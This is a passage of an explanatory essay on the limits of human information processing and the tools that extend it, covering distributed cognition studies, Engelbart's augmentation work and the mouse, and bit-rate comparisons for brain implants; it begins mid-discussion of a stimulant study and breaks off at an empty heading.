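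The drugs' effects also varied between people. Those who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, while those who did worse on the placebo tended to gain more. A drug could therefore help a struggling worker but hold back a good one. The study had only 40 volunteers, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

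Trials of brain training and stimulants mostly count correct answers on tests that last minutes, so they don't show whether either changes how many deliberate choices a person can make per second over a working day. Bowman and colleagues gave single stimulant doses, at the high end of what doctors prescribe, to people who had never taken psychiatric drugs. People who regularly take smaller doses might respond differently.

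## Instruments, charts and notation that spare attention

A lawyer has to hold four parts of a contract in mind at once to judge its penalty clause, unless she copies them onto a sheet of paper. Memory training would hardly increase the number of parts she can hold in mind, but she can write down as many as fit on the page.

Her sheet is an external representation, meaning a mark, display or object outside the head that carries part of a problem. Such things can store information, and according to *Distributed Cognition* (2000), people's physical surroundings also let them do a task with different mental processes, such as looking instead of calculating. Distributed cognition is the study of how people think with each other and with their equipment. Two of its best-known cases come from a ship's bridge and an airliner's cockpit.

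### How bearings become a position

Hutchins (1995) traces *Cognition in the Wild* to a day in November 1980 on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship arriving in Seattle from the Pacific. On the open sea, one person usually navigates. Near a port, the crew has to fix the ship's position every few minutes, which can be more work than one person can manage, so a team takes over.

*Cognition in the Wild* follows each bearing, the compass direction of a landmark, from one instrument to the next. A sailor on the side of the ship sights a lighthouse through an alidade, a telescope mounted over a compass, reads the angle, and telephones it to a recorder, who logs it. A plotter then sets the angle on a hoey, a protractor with one long arm, and draws a line on the chart through the lighthouse. The ship must be somewhere on that line. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the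 two cross. A third line is used to check the position, because the lines from three accurate bearings should meet almost at a point.

Suppose the lighthouse lies exactly north-east of the ship and a church tower exactly north-west, and the tower is 4 miles due west of the lighthouse. To calculate the ship's position, let it be x miles east and d miles south of the tower. The bearings give x/d = tan 45° and (4 − x)/d = tan 45°, so x and d are both 2. The plotter gets the same answer by drawing two lines and looking at where they cross. With less convenient angles, the trigonometry would be harder, but the lines would be just as easy to draw.

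The plotter can also find the ship's speed with hardly any calculation, by dropping two zeros from the distance in yards between two positions three minutes apart. A ship that covers 1,500 yards in that time is making 15 knots, because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour.

Nobody on the team works out the position alone. The sailor at the alidade knows one angle, the recorder has a column of numbers, and the plotter may never have seen the lighthouse. They also depend on surveyors who measured the coast years earlier. But one navigator with enough time could carry out every step, so the extra people only add speed. The chart and the hoey save work no matter how many people use them.

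### How a cockpit keeps track of speeds

An airliner has to slow down to land, but its wings are shaped for fast flight and stop holding it up below a certain speed. The crew therefore change the shape of the wings in stages by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how crews of the MD-80 jet handle these speeds, based on the airline's manual and more than 100 flights he observed from various cockpits.

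About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a gauge, say 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds. The card lists eight speeds, so choosing it settles all eight at once. If the booklet had 32 cards, that choice would take five bits. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, along the edge of their own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots, the settings for this weight. The highest is the minimum speed before any panels are extended, and the lowest is the landing speed.

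As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches one marker after another, and the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting as the needle nears each one. The crew no longer have to remember the speeds, but they still have to remember which setting goes with each marker.

A fifth marker, orange and known as the salmon bug, shows the target speed. During the final approach, the pilot who is not flying must speak up if the aircraft is more than 5 knots too fast or too slow. Without the marker, that pilot would have to remember the target of 128 knots, read 134 from the dial and subtract. But the base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide, so the pilot only has to see whether the needle points at any part of it. An engineer who specified a similar dial for Boeing told Hutchins that the specification did not give the width of the base. The designers had drawn the bug to be easy to find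 without hiding more than one large mark on the scale, and pilots discovered for themselves that they could use its width to check the 5-knot limits.

Hutchins objects to calling the markers memory aids, because they do not improve anyone's memory. With the markers, pilots judge whether two things are close together instead of remembering and subtracting. Setting the markers is an extra task, but pilots do it when they have time, and it spares them some thinking during the approach, when they are busiest.

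This account rests on observation and manuals, so it does not measure how much time the markers save or how many errors they prevent. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that it also does not describe the cockpit as a whole. Laboratory tasks are simpler, but they let researchers separate the ways in which objects help.

### Storage: long multiplication on paper

Multiplying 73 by 27 takes the same steps mentally as on paper, but a person doing it mentally has to remember every digit that a later step will need.

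| Step | Digits to keep in mind without paper | With paper |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problem | 4 | 0 |
| 7 × 3 = 21: put down 1, carry 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 × 7 + 2 = 51, making 511 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 × 7 = 14, making 146 tens, or 1,460 | 6 | 0 |
| 511 + 1,460 = 1,971 | 4 | 0 |

Six digits are more than the four or so chunks that most people can hold, though someone who remembers 511 as a single number has fewer chunks to hold. Someone multiplying two three-digit numbers mentally may have to remember three rows of four digits, twelve in all, before the final addition. On paper, they still have to remember at most one carried digit between steps.

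Paper does not reduce the number of steps, since the person still has to recall four products, one after another. A better notation can reduce it. Zhang and Norman (1994) illustrate this in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* by writing the same problem as LXXIII × XXVII. Multiplying every symbol in one Roman numeral by every symbol in the other would take 30 products. Arabic numerals require only four because a digit's position shows whether it counts units or tens.

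### Search: why diagrams help

The sheet of paper helps less if the lawyer has to read all of it to find one date. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) compared the effort of finding information in sentences and in diagrams. Their main example is a physics problem in which two weights hang from ropes and three pulleys, and the solver has to find how much heavier one weight must be than the other if nothing moves.

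If the lighter weight is 1, its rope has a tension of 1. The rope runs over pulley A to the heavier weight, so it pulls up on each weight with a force of 1 and down on pulley A with a force of 2. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which therefore has a tension of 2. The second rope passes under pulley C and pulls it up on both sides, with a total force of 4. Pulley C and the first rope together hold up the heavier weight, so that weight is 4 + 1 = 5.

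Most readers will want to draw this problem, as did everyone Larkin and Simon watched attempt it. In their model, a solver working from a list of statements had to examine 138 items in seven steps, because facts about one rope were scattered through the list. A solver working from a diagram hardly had to search, because each rope or pulley it needed was always beside the last one. The model searches the list in a fixed order, and a person with a good index would do better, so 138 does not measure how much searching a diagram saves people.

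Larkin and Simon give three reasons why diagrams help. Diagrams can put facts that people use together in the same place. They also make many labels unnecessary, because a solver can point to a rope instead of remembering that it is rope R. Finally, they let people see things they would have to work out from text. Anyone who draws a rectangle and its two diagonals will see where the diagonals cross, even if the instructions didn't include a crossing. Economists do the same when they find a market price by looking for the point where the supply and demand curves meet.

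A diagram is useful only to someone who knows how to read it. Students who have not learned to make inferences about forces from a diagram may find it no help, and Larkin and Simon suggest that this is why some of them refuse to draw one.

### Constraints: rules built into objects

Some objects make it unnecessary to remember a rule, because they prevent people from breaking it. Zhang and Norman tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move three objects of different sizes between three places. In their version, the rules were:

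1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object in any place.

Eighteen students solved the puzzle in three forms, in random order. With oranges on plates, they had to remember all three rules. With rings on poles, they did not need to remember rule 3, because the largest ring was always on top and the others were trapped beneath it. With full cups of coffee, they did not need to remember rule 2 either, because putting a smaller cup on top of a larger one would spill the coffee. Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment:

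| Version | Rules to remember | Time (seconds) | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee cups | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The students were more than twice as fast with the cups as with the oranges, although both puzzles can be solved in seven moves. The difference between rings and cups was not statistically significant. Every error broke a rule that the students had to remember rather than one that the objects enforced.

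The cups may also have suggested a better strategy. In 16 of the 18 games with cups, players moved the smallest cup to its final place first, compared with 11 games with oranges and 10 with rings. But the coffee rule is weaker than a physical barrier because it depends on players caring about spills.

Building more rules into an object can make a task slower. In another of Zhang and Norman's experiments, students had to remember only rule 1, while the objects enforced up to three others. The more rules the objects enforced, the longer the puzzle took, even after allowing for the extra moves it needed. Building in a rule helps when it saves people from having to remember one that would apply anyway.

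### Perception: turning a piece to see it

People also change their surroundings to help themselves think. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, separate pragmatic actions, which bring a person closer to a physical goal, from epistemic actions, which are physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. They studied Tetris, in which players turn and shift falling pieces to fill rows, because its time pressure should make wasted moves rare.

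Players turned the pieces more than they needed to, exceeding the average of 1.5 turns that a piece with four orientations should need if its starting and landing orientations are random. Some turned a piece before it had fully appeared at the top of the screen, which let them see its whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They did this most often when neither the visible part nor its column identified the piece. A player who does not yet know the shape cannot be lining it up to land, so these early turns are good evidence for epistemic action.

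A player can rotate a Tetris piece 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds by pressing a key, but Kirsh and Maglio estimate that imagining the rotation takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Their estimate comes from a pilot test in which three players saw two shapes and pressed a button to show whether they matched. It seems to include the time for seeing the shapes and responding, so the actual difference is probably smaller.

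In about 1% of drops, players first moved the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count columns. They did so mainly when the piece had a long way to fall, which makes its column harder to judge by eye. These drops averaged 19 to 20 squares, compared with 13 to 16 for ordinary ones.

It is less clear whether such moves are a mark of skill. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that people learning Tetris undid a larger share of their moves as they improved, but later research with a wider range of players found that moves of this kind became rarer with expertise. The categories also overlap, as Loader (2012) points out in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*. One turn can both show the player what a piece is and bring it closer to where it will land.

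### What people forget once they have written it down

Cognitive offloading means relying on something outside the head to reduce mental work. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* notes that reminders can cut memory errors in experiments to a tenth or less. But people who expect to have a list may not bother to learn what is on it.

Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, tested this with 40 students over video calls. The students twice typed a list of 20 words and then used it in a memory test, answering almost perfectly. They then typed a third list of 48 words in eight categories, such as fruit. Half knew they would not have this list during the test. The others expected to have it, as before, but the experimenters withheld it.

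All the students had seen and typed the same words, but those who expected to have the list recalled fewer of them and made less use of the categories. Earlier experiments had found that memory for a list's general theme survived offloading, perhaps because each list had only one theme. If the new result holds more widely, a lawyer who relies on her notes may lose some of her sense of how a contract fits together, as well as its details. She might then miss a conflict between two clauses because she would have no reason to look them up.

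### Finding, reading and trusting

An external record saves time only if people can quickly find what they need in it. If the lawyer has 40 loose notes and looks through half of them at two seconds each, a search takes 40 seconds, and remembering one definition might be quicker. Making the notes also takes time, and *Get the unbalance right* reports that people tend to offload more than they need to.

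Pilots have to divide their visual attention between several cockpit displays and the view outside. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying says aloud how far the speed is from the target, so the other can listen while watching the aircraft's path. This works because hearing is less busy than sight at that point, but a stream of spoken warnings would soon create the same problem for hearing.

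Copies can also make a mistake look reliable. If a pilot opens the booklet at the wrong card, both dials will match the card and each other, but all the speeds will be wrong. The pilot can catch the error by comparing the weight printed on the card with the gauge just above it, because the gauge does not depend on which card the pilot chose.

### Whether a notebook is part of the mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there, and Inga, who remembers the address. In their view, Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory, and it counts as part of his own memory because he always carries it and trusts what it contains.

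The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that Otto's notebook could be closely connected to his thinking without being part of it. The disagreement affects what counts as a person's capacity. If Clark and Chalmers are right, writing greatly enlarged human minds even though brains stayed much the same, but if Adams and Aizawa are right, it only gave people better tools.

The serial bottleneck remains on either view. A notebook ten times as thick could hold ten times as many addresses, but Otto would still read them one at a time.

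## Engelbart's programme to widen the interface between people and computers

By the 1940s scientists were publishing far more than any of them could read, and more room for notes would not have helped. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, proposed the memex, a desk that would hold its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm. It was never built, but it would have let the owner link any two items and retrace the chain of links years later. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) describes the memex as a response to information overload.

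Ashby argued in 1956 that machines could amplify intelligence. He treated solving a problem as selecting the right possibility from many. For an engineer, finding the sharpest of a million lens designs takes about 20 bits of selection. If she gives a computer a test for sharpness, it can try every design and make that selection for her, even though her instructions don't identify the sharpest one. This method works only for problems where she can state a test.

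To find out how researchers spend their time, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his own in 1957. He reports in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the data and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

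By Amdahl's law, a machine that did the 85% instantly would have made Licklider 6.7 times as fast. This figure is rough because the log covers only Licklider, who gave up recording everything when it took up too much of his day. It may also be too low, because he admitted that he often chose problems whose clerical work was manageable, and a machine would have let him attempt others.

### A person and their tools as one system

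Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), turned these ideas into a research programme in 1962. It became the best-known work in intelligence augmentation, the tradition that tries to make people more capable through better tools, methods and interfaces. *Augmenting Human Intellect* starts from the limits of the body. People affect the world only through their movements and know it only through their senses. They also think in small steps, and they can solve large problems because their culture has taught them ways to divide a problem into manageable steps.

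Engelbart sorted the ways people extend their abilities into artefacts, language, methods and training. A person writing a memo uses paper (an artefact), the concept of a memo (language), a habit of outlining before drafting (a method) and years of schooling (training). Engelbart treated the person and all four as one system, because a change in one part can make changes in others worthwhile.

Engelbart's example was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any line the user swept it over. Copying is a simple skill, but if it takes almost no effort, a writer can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. It also becomes worthwhile to keep files of reusable passages and to plan a text in more complicated ways.

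Engelbart hoped that tools would amplify what people could do, and did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence. A person would still send the computer few bits, but each would set off more work, and the computer would send back a display arranged for the person's current question.

### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart couldn't yet build such a system, so he tested the idea in reverse, by making a writing tool harder to use. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and used it to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization", which has about 55 characters. The times come from *Augmenting Human Intellect*, and the rates assume Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character.

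| Writing tool | Time (seconds) | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 | 7.9 |
| Pencil | 20 | 2.8 |
| Pencil on a brick, large letters | 42 | 1.3 |
| Pencil on a brick, ordinary letters | 65 | 0.8 |

Engelbart inferred that a civilisation with only brick-sized pencils would have kept fewer records, calculated less and developed different concepts. In a later talk that Roach quotes, Engelbart called it happenstance that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do. Nelson (1974), in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines*, admired the test as a way of explaining augmentation before anyone could demonstrate it.

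Engelbart's experiment with a pencil attached to a brick shows very little. It measured how long copying one sentence took, and his claims about concepts and civilisation are conjecture. It also doesn't follow that a faster tool helps as much as a slower one hurts. Suppose a writer needs 40 seconds to think of a sentence and can write while thinking. With the brick, the sentence takes 65 seconds because writing is slower than thinking. With an ordinary pencil it takes 40 seconds, and a typewriter saves no more time because the writer still needs 40 seconds to think. For Engelbart's programme to work, computers had to shorten the thinking time too, by making it easier to find, compare and rearrange what the writer was thinking about.

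### The oNLine System

Engelbart demonstrated his group's oNLine System (NLS) in San Francisco in December 1968. He sat on stage at a screen with a keyboard in front of him, a mouse under his right hand and a set of five piano-like keys under his left. The computer was at SRI, about 30 miles away.

NLS stored text as an outline that a user could collapse or expand. Electronics (1969) compared this to reading the labels on file drawers, then the folder labels in one drawer, then the headings of the papers, then the papers. Suppose a report has eight chapters, each with eight sections of eight paragraphs, 512 paragraphs in all. A reader who opens one chapter and then one section looks at three lists of eight lines, 24 lines in total, and makes three choices of 3 bits each. This suits someone who has to read one line at a time, if the headings are good enough to choose by.

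A user could point at a reference and see the cited passage almost at once. During the demonstration, colleagues at SRI appeared by video on part of Engelbart's screen and worked with him on the same text.

### How the mouse won its trials

In 1964 and 1965 Engelbart's group tried several devices for selecting things on a screen: a light pen, a joystick, a tablet, a lever worked by the knee and their own invention, the mouse. The mouse rolled on two small wheels set at right angles, one to track movement up and down and the other to track movement left and right.

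In *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, English, Engelbart and Berman (1967) found that the mouse was the fastest device they tested. People using it took an average of 1.93 seconds to select a character and 1.68 seconds to select a word. But they concluded that the choice of device should depend more on how easily the hand could reach it and take control of it than on speed and accuracy. Engelbart (1973) explained that a light pen tired the arm, and users had to keep picking it up and putting it down. A mouse stayed where they had left it, and they could use it among papers and coffee cups.

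Engelbart's group also tried pointing devices controlled by other parts of the body. In *Doug Engelbart Discusses Mouse Alternatives*, he recalled one that worked but gave him neck cramps after ten minutes. He thought the cramps would pass with practice, but the mouse gave good results with much less practice.

The best early measurements are in Card, English and Burr's *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys* (1978). Four students with little or no computer experience practised on each of four devices for several hours. They then moved a hand from the keyboard to the device and selected highlighted words. The researchers excluded a fifth student who was much slower.

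| Device | Time per selection (seconds) | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1.66 | 5% |
| Joystick | 1.83 | 11% |
| Keys that jump by character, word, line or paragraph | 2.26 | 9% |
| Arrow keys | 2.51 | 13% |

The study tested only four students, and English had done much of the engineering on the mouse. But the times also fitted the formula that Fitts had found for arm movements. Each extra bit of precision took 0.096 seconds with the mouse (about 10.4 bits per second), compared with about 0.08 seconds with a finger or stylus (12.5 bits per second). The mouse was therefore already close to the limit of the hand, and a better pointing device could speed up this part of the job by only about a fifth.

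The complete action is much slower. Reaching for the mouse took 0.36 seconds, and gripping it, pressing the button and other steps that don't depend on the target took about another second. For a single character 8 centimetres away, Card and colleagues' formula gives 1.87 seconds for a selection of about 5 bits, or 2.7 bits per second.

### Why the keyset did not spread

Engelbart's chord keyset was meant to let users enter commands with the left hand while they pointed with the right. It had five keys, and the user pressed one or more at once, like a chord on a piano. This gave 31 possible chords, 26 of which stood for letters. A practised user could point at a word with one hand and type the command to delete it with the other, without looking away from the screen.

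Engelbart had calculated that one selection with a pointer took about as much effort as three to six keystrokes. A screen rarely offers more than 26 choices, so if each had a letter beside it, the user could pick one with a single chord on the keyset. By this reckoning, clicking on a menu wastes effort. He suspected that somebody could design a keyboard system that worked better than the mouse and keyset together.

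The mouse nevertheless spread, but the keyset did not. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, work from Engelbart's laboratory passed to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, then to Apple and the wider market. Apple's Macintosh of 1984 had a mouse and menus, but no keyset.

Difficulty can't fully explain why the keyset didn't catch on, because users got some benefit from it after a few hours. But it was slower than a keyboard for continuous text. Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, cites anecdotes that put it at no more than about 50 words a minute, and notes that stenographers, who also press chords, regularly exceed 180. People who bought a computer already had a keyboard for entering letters, whereas the mouse let them point at things on the screen, which the keyboard did badly. Keyboard shortcuts later gave the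 left hand much of what the keyset had offered, without an extra device.

Engelbart also had different users in mind from the computer industry. He thought designers worried too much about making systems easy to learn, and he expected professionals to spend years mastering special languages for working with computers. He pointed out that nobody expects to learn to drive in a few minutes. That reasoning holds for someone who edits text all day, but manufacturers also had to sell to people who might use a program twice a month. A menu lets those people recognise a command instead of remembering it.

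### Using each tool to build the next

Engelbart's laboratory, which had about 50 people at its peak, wrote its programs and reports in NLS, so any improvement to the system also helped the people improving it. He called this bootstrapping. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes it as using research results to improve how the researchers themselves work, and the Computer History Museum says he meant it to improve how organisations work as well as their computers.

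Amdahl's law suggests a limit to how far progress can accelerate when each tool makes the next one easier to build. Suppose a team takes ten months to build a tool, spending four deciding what to build and six writing, searching and correcting. If each new tool halves the time for writing, searching and correcting, the next three tools take 7, 5.5 and 4.75 months. No later tool can take less than four months unless the tools also speed up the deciding.

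A group that builds for itself may also become unlike other users. Members of Engelbart's group had time to train, colleagues to ask and a strong interest in the system. Sitaker argues that Engelbart stayed attached to the keyset he had imagined in 1962 when he could have switched to a stenographer's keyboard. Bootstrapping should have exposed that kind of mistake, but people who have mastered a tool are poor judges of how much effort it takes to learn.

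### Whether people solved problems better

Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, set a standard for success that moving text around faster does not meet. People should understand complex situations faster or better, and they should find solutions faster, find better solutions, or solve problems they could not solve before.

Retrieving, rearranging and sharing text almost certainly became much faster. There is less evidence on whether thinking improved, and much of it comes from students. In 2003 Amie Goldberg, Michael Russell and Abigail Cook combined studies comparing pupils who wrote on computers with pupils who wrote on paper. The pupils with computers wrote about 0.5 standard deviations more, and the quality of their writing was about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Easier revision improved their writing, but essays are very different from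 the problems of diplomats and scientists that Engelbart had in mind.

Andrew Dillon and Ralph Gabbard reviewed experiments on learning from linked text in 1998 and concluded that it helped mainly when people had to search quickly through long or multiple documents and compare what they found. They saw little advantage over paper for understanding in general.

The clearest cases of people solving problems that had been beyond them seem closer to Ashby's idea than to Engelbart's. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1850s. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. The gain came from the computer's ability to check so many cases, and a better screen or pointer would have added little.

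Results across whole fields are hard to interpret. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, even though the later researchers had far better tools. The tools may have helped a great deal while the problems got harder even faster, but the figures don't show the acceleration expected from bootstrapping.

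Sitaker, a programmer, asked whether he could do in a day what would have taken him months in 1962. He could for some calculations, such as finding that 95 words make up half of a large sample of British English, which took him four minutes and an eight-line program. He could also use online reference works to quickly answer questions that other people had already settled. But he still mostly used typed notes, pencil and paper to work out something new. This is one person's impression, but it fits the experiments on linked text.

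### Later tools for thought

Alan Kay, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto centre in the 1970s, thought Engelbart's heirs should let people build their own tools. He designed a notebook-sized computer for children and a programming language, Smalltalk, in which they could write simulations. Kay has since complained that commercial computers mostly imitate paper. A child can read about an epidemic on a screen as in a book, but makes better use of the computer by changing the infection rate in a simulation and seeing what happens.

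The designer Bret Victor has made a similar point about programming. In a 2012 talk he showed a program whose picture changed as he edited the code, so the programmer does not have to imagine the result of each change, just as Tetris players turn a piece to avoid having to imagine it turned. After Engelbart died in 2013, Victor objected to remembering him for the mouse. In Victor's view, Engelbart's real subject was people thinking together in a shared space, which current screen-sharing programs resemble only superficially.

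Michael Nielsen (2015) used long multiplication on paper to introduce Engelbart's report to a group of programmers. In work on memory in 2019, he and Andy Matuschak described an online introduction to quantum computing with questions built into the text, which readers answered again at growing intervals. Many readers remembered the answers for weeks or months, but the data covered only recall and did not show that readers could solve new problems in physics. Matuschak and Nielsen suggested that such tools are rare because they are expensive to invent and cheap for competitors to copy.

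Language models make one of Engelbart's proposals much easier to carry out. He wanted a computer to pull out every statement that bore on a particular consideration and show them in order. In the 1960s, somebody first had to mark the relevant statements, but a language model can try to find them in ordinary text. If a lawyer asks for everything in her 100,000-word contract that affects late delivery, she may get 1,500 words, which take about six minutes to read instead of seven hours. But if the model leaves out an exception, she can't tell from the shorter text that anything is missing.

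Researchers used the old name for this work, Tools for Thought, for a 2025 conference workshop on how generative AI could protect and improve human thinking. One concern was that people might stop doing the thinking that the tools were supposed to improve. Also in 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot establish cause and effect. Many respondents said their effort had shifted from producing material to checking and combining it, which still requires one person to read it.

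Licklider did not expect this partnership to last for ever. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would be able to do useful thinking in about 1980. He thought that left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads him as saying that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation. Until then, Licklider wrote, people would set the goals and judge the results. His calculating and plotting machines would not have speeded up those parts of the work.

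## Brain implants as a faster channel to the computer

Engelbart's mouse was already almost as fast as the hand that moved it, so a much faster way to control a computer would have to bypass the hand. A brain-computer interface does this by reading signals from the brain. Neuralink, which Elon Musk and others founded in 2016, makes the best-known implants of this kind. They are for people with paralysis, but Musk hopes healthy people will use them too. In 2018 he said that people have "a bandwidth problem" with computers because fingers are too slow, and that a faster link would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

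Musk made the case at more length in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He argued that people communicate at less than one bit per second averaged over a day, while an AI might manage trillions, so even a friendly AI would feel as if it were talking to a tree. He hoped implants would reach 100 or 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years. In September 2026, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second and said faster communication would help align machines with people.

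Musk's daily average is about right. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day produces some 80,000 bits in 86,400 seconds, or just under one bit per second. But most of those seconds are spent sleeping, listening or having nothing to say, and a faster channel would not change that. A channel carrying a million bits per second could send 200,000 words, or two of the lawyer's contracts, every second, but only if the user could think of them that fast.

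Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would send about ten bits per second through any implant, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. They call his view the Musk illusion. A person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all at once.

### From firing neurons to words

An implant's electrodes usually sit in or on the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the user tries to move a hand to the right and 10 times when they try to move it to the left. A rate of 25 then suggests a slow movement to the right. One neuron is too noisy to rely on, so a program called a decoder combines the activity of many neurons and updates a cursor on the screen several times a second. To train the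 decoder, the user tries to follow a cursor that the computer is moving, and the program learns which patterns of firing go with each direction.

With a handwriting implant, the user imagines moving a pen, and the decoder estimates which letter they are forming. With a speech implant, they try to say the words, and the decoder estimates the sounds. A language model then picks the most likely sentence. If the signals fit "bet" and "pet" equally well, the model will choose "pet" in a sentence about a vet. It may also replace an unusual word that the user intended.

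### Three ways of counting bits

Neuralink tests cursor control with a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the user has to click it. For a grid of N squares, the score is:

rate = log₂(N − 1) × (right clicks − wrong clicks) / time

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for 9.8 bits, so 60 correct clicks and two wrong ones in a minute give 9.5 bits per second. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, reached 9.51 in 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, and the company's best-scoring employee reached 17.1 without an implant. In 2017, the best of three people with earlier implants reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives a range of 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse,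 and by January 2026 several implant users had exceeded that.

Other researchers use a measure based on Fitts's work. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, had 48 able-bodied people click on targets of various sizes and distances, and calculated:

throughput = log₂(d/w + 1) / time

Here d is the distance to the target and w is a width based on how much the person's clicks scatter. With a mouse, people averaged 6.03 bits per second when moving back and forth between two targets and 5.17 when moving around a ring of eight.

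The two scores aren't comparable. On the 900-square grid, a click on a square 15 squares away counts for 9.8 bits by Neuralink's formula but about 4 by Fitts's. At one click a second, someone with Arbaugh's score would get about 4 bits per second in the mouse trial. Typing English on a screen keyboard at that rate would produce one letter a second, or 1 bit per second. Larger keys would be quicker to hit, but even three letters a second would be only 3 bits per second.

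Pino and colleagues also tested a headband that needs no surgery. People clenched their jaws to click, tensed their foreheads to move the pointer up and glanced sideways to move it across. They averaged 0.35 and 0.43 bits per second in the two tests. They had about an hour of training on the headband and years of experience with a mouse, and the headband mostly reads muscles and eye movements. The trial is therefore a comparison of two ways of pointing and provides little evidence about implants.

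### Handwriting and speech

Counting text at Shannon's 1 bit per character puts implants on the same scale as typing and speech. It also keeps the language model from inflating the result, because the count already leaves out most of what a reader could predict. The first two implants in the table come from Zheng and Meister. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares the speech implants.

| Method | Speed | Words wrong | Bits per second | Counting only correct words |
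|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | – | 1.5 | – |
| Speech implant, Stanford, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 23.8% | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Speech implant, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 words a minute | 25% | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Speech implant, Neuralink, 2026 | 75 words a minute | 5.8% | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Average typist | 52 words a minute | – | 4.3 | – |
| Fast typist | 120 words a minute | – | 10 | – |
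| Speech at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 words a minute | – | 13 | – |

Speech implants are now faster than the average typist but only about half as fast as ordinary speech. Accuracy has improved more than speed since 2023. Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute comes from one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, in his first week with the device. The company has not disclosed whether this was his average or his best speed, or whether he chose the sentences himself. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the trial will have about six participants, and its main purpose is to test whether the surgery or the device harms them.

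*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) provides the best evidence from daily life. It reports that a man with ALS uses his implant without researchers present and works full time. In 19 months at home, he used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced over 180,000 sentences. That is about 47 sentences an hour, or about 0.7 bits per second if the sentences averaged ten words. Like anyone who can speak, he was presumably listening, thinking or doing something else for most of that time.

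These results don't show whether Musk or his critics are right, because both would expect implants to improve until they matched ordinary speech. They disagree about what happens after that. Today's users also have diseases or injuries that may slow them down, and their implants reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. A better test would be whether a person who can speak normally communicates faster through an implant than aloud.

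### Recording, decoding and confirming

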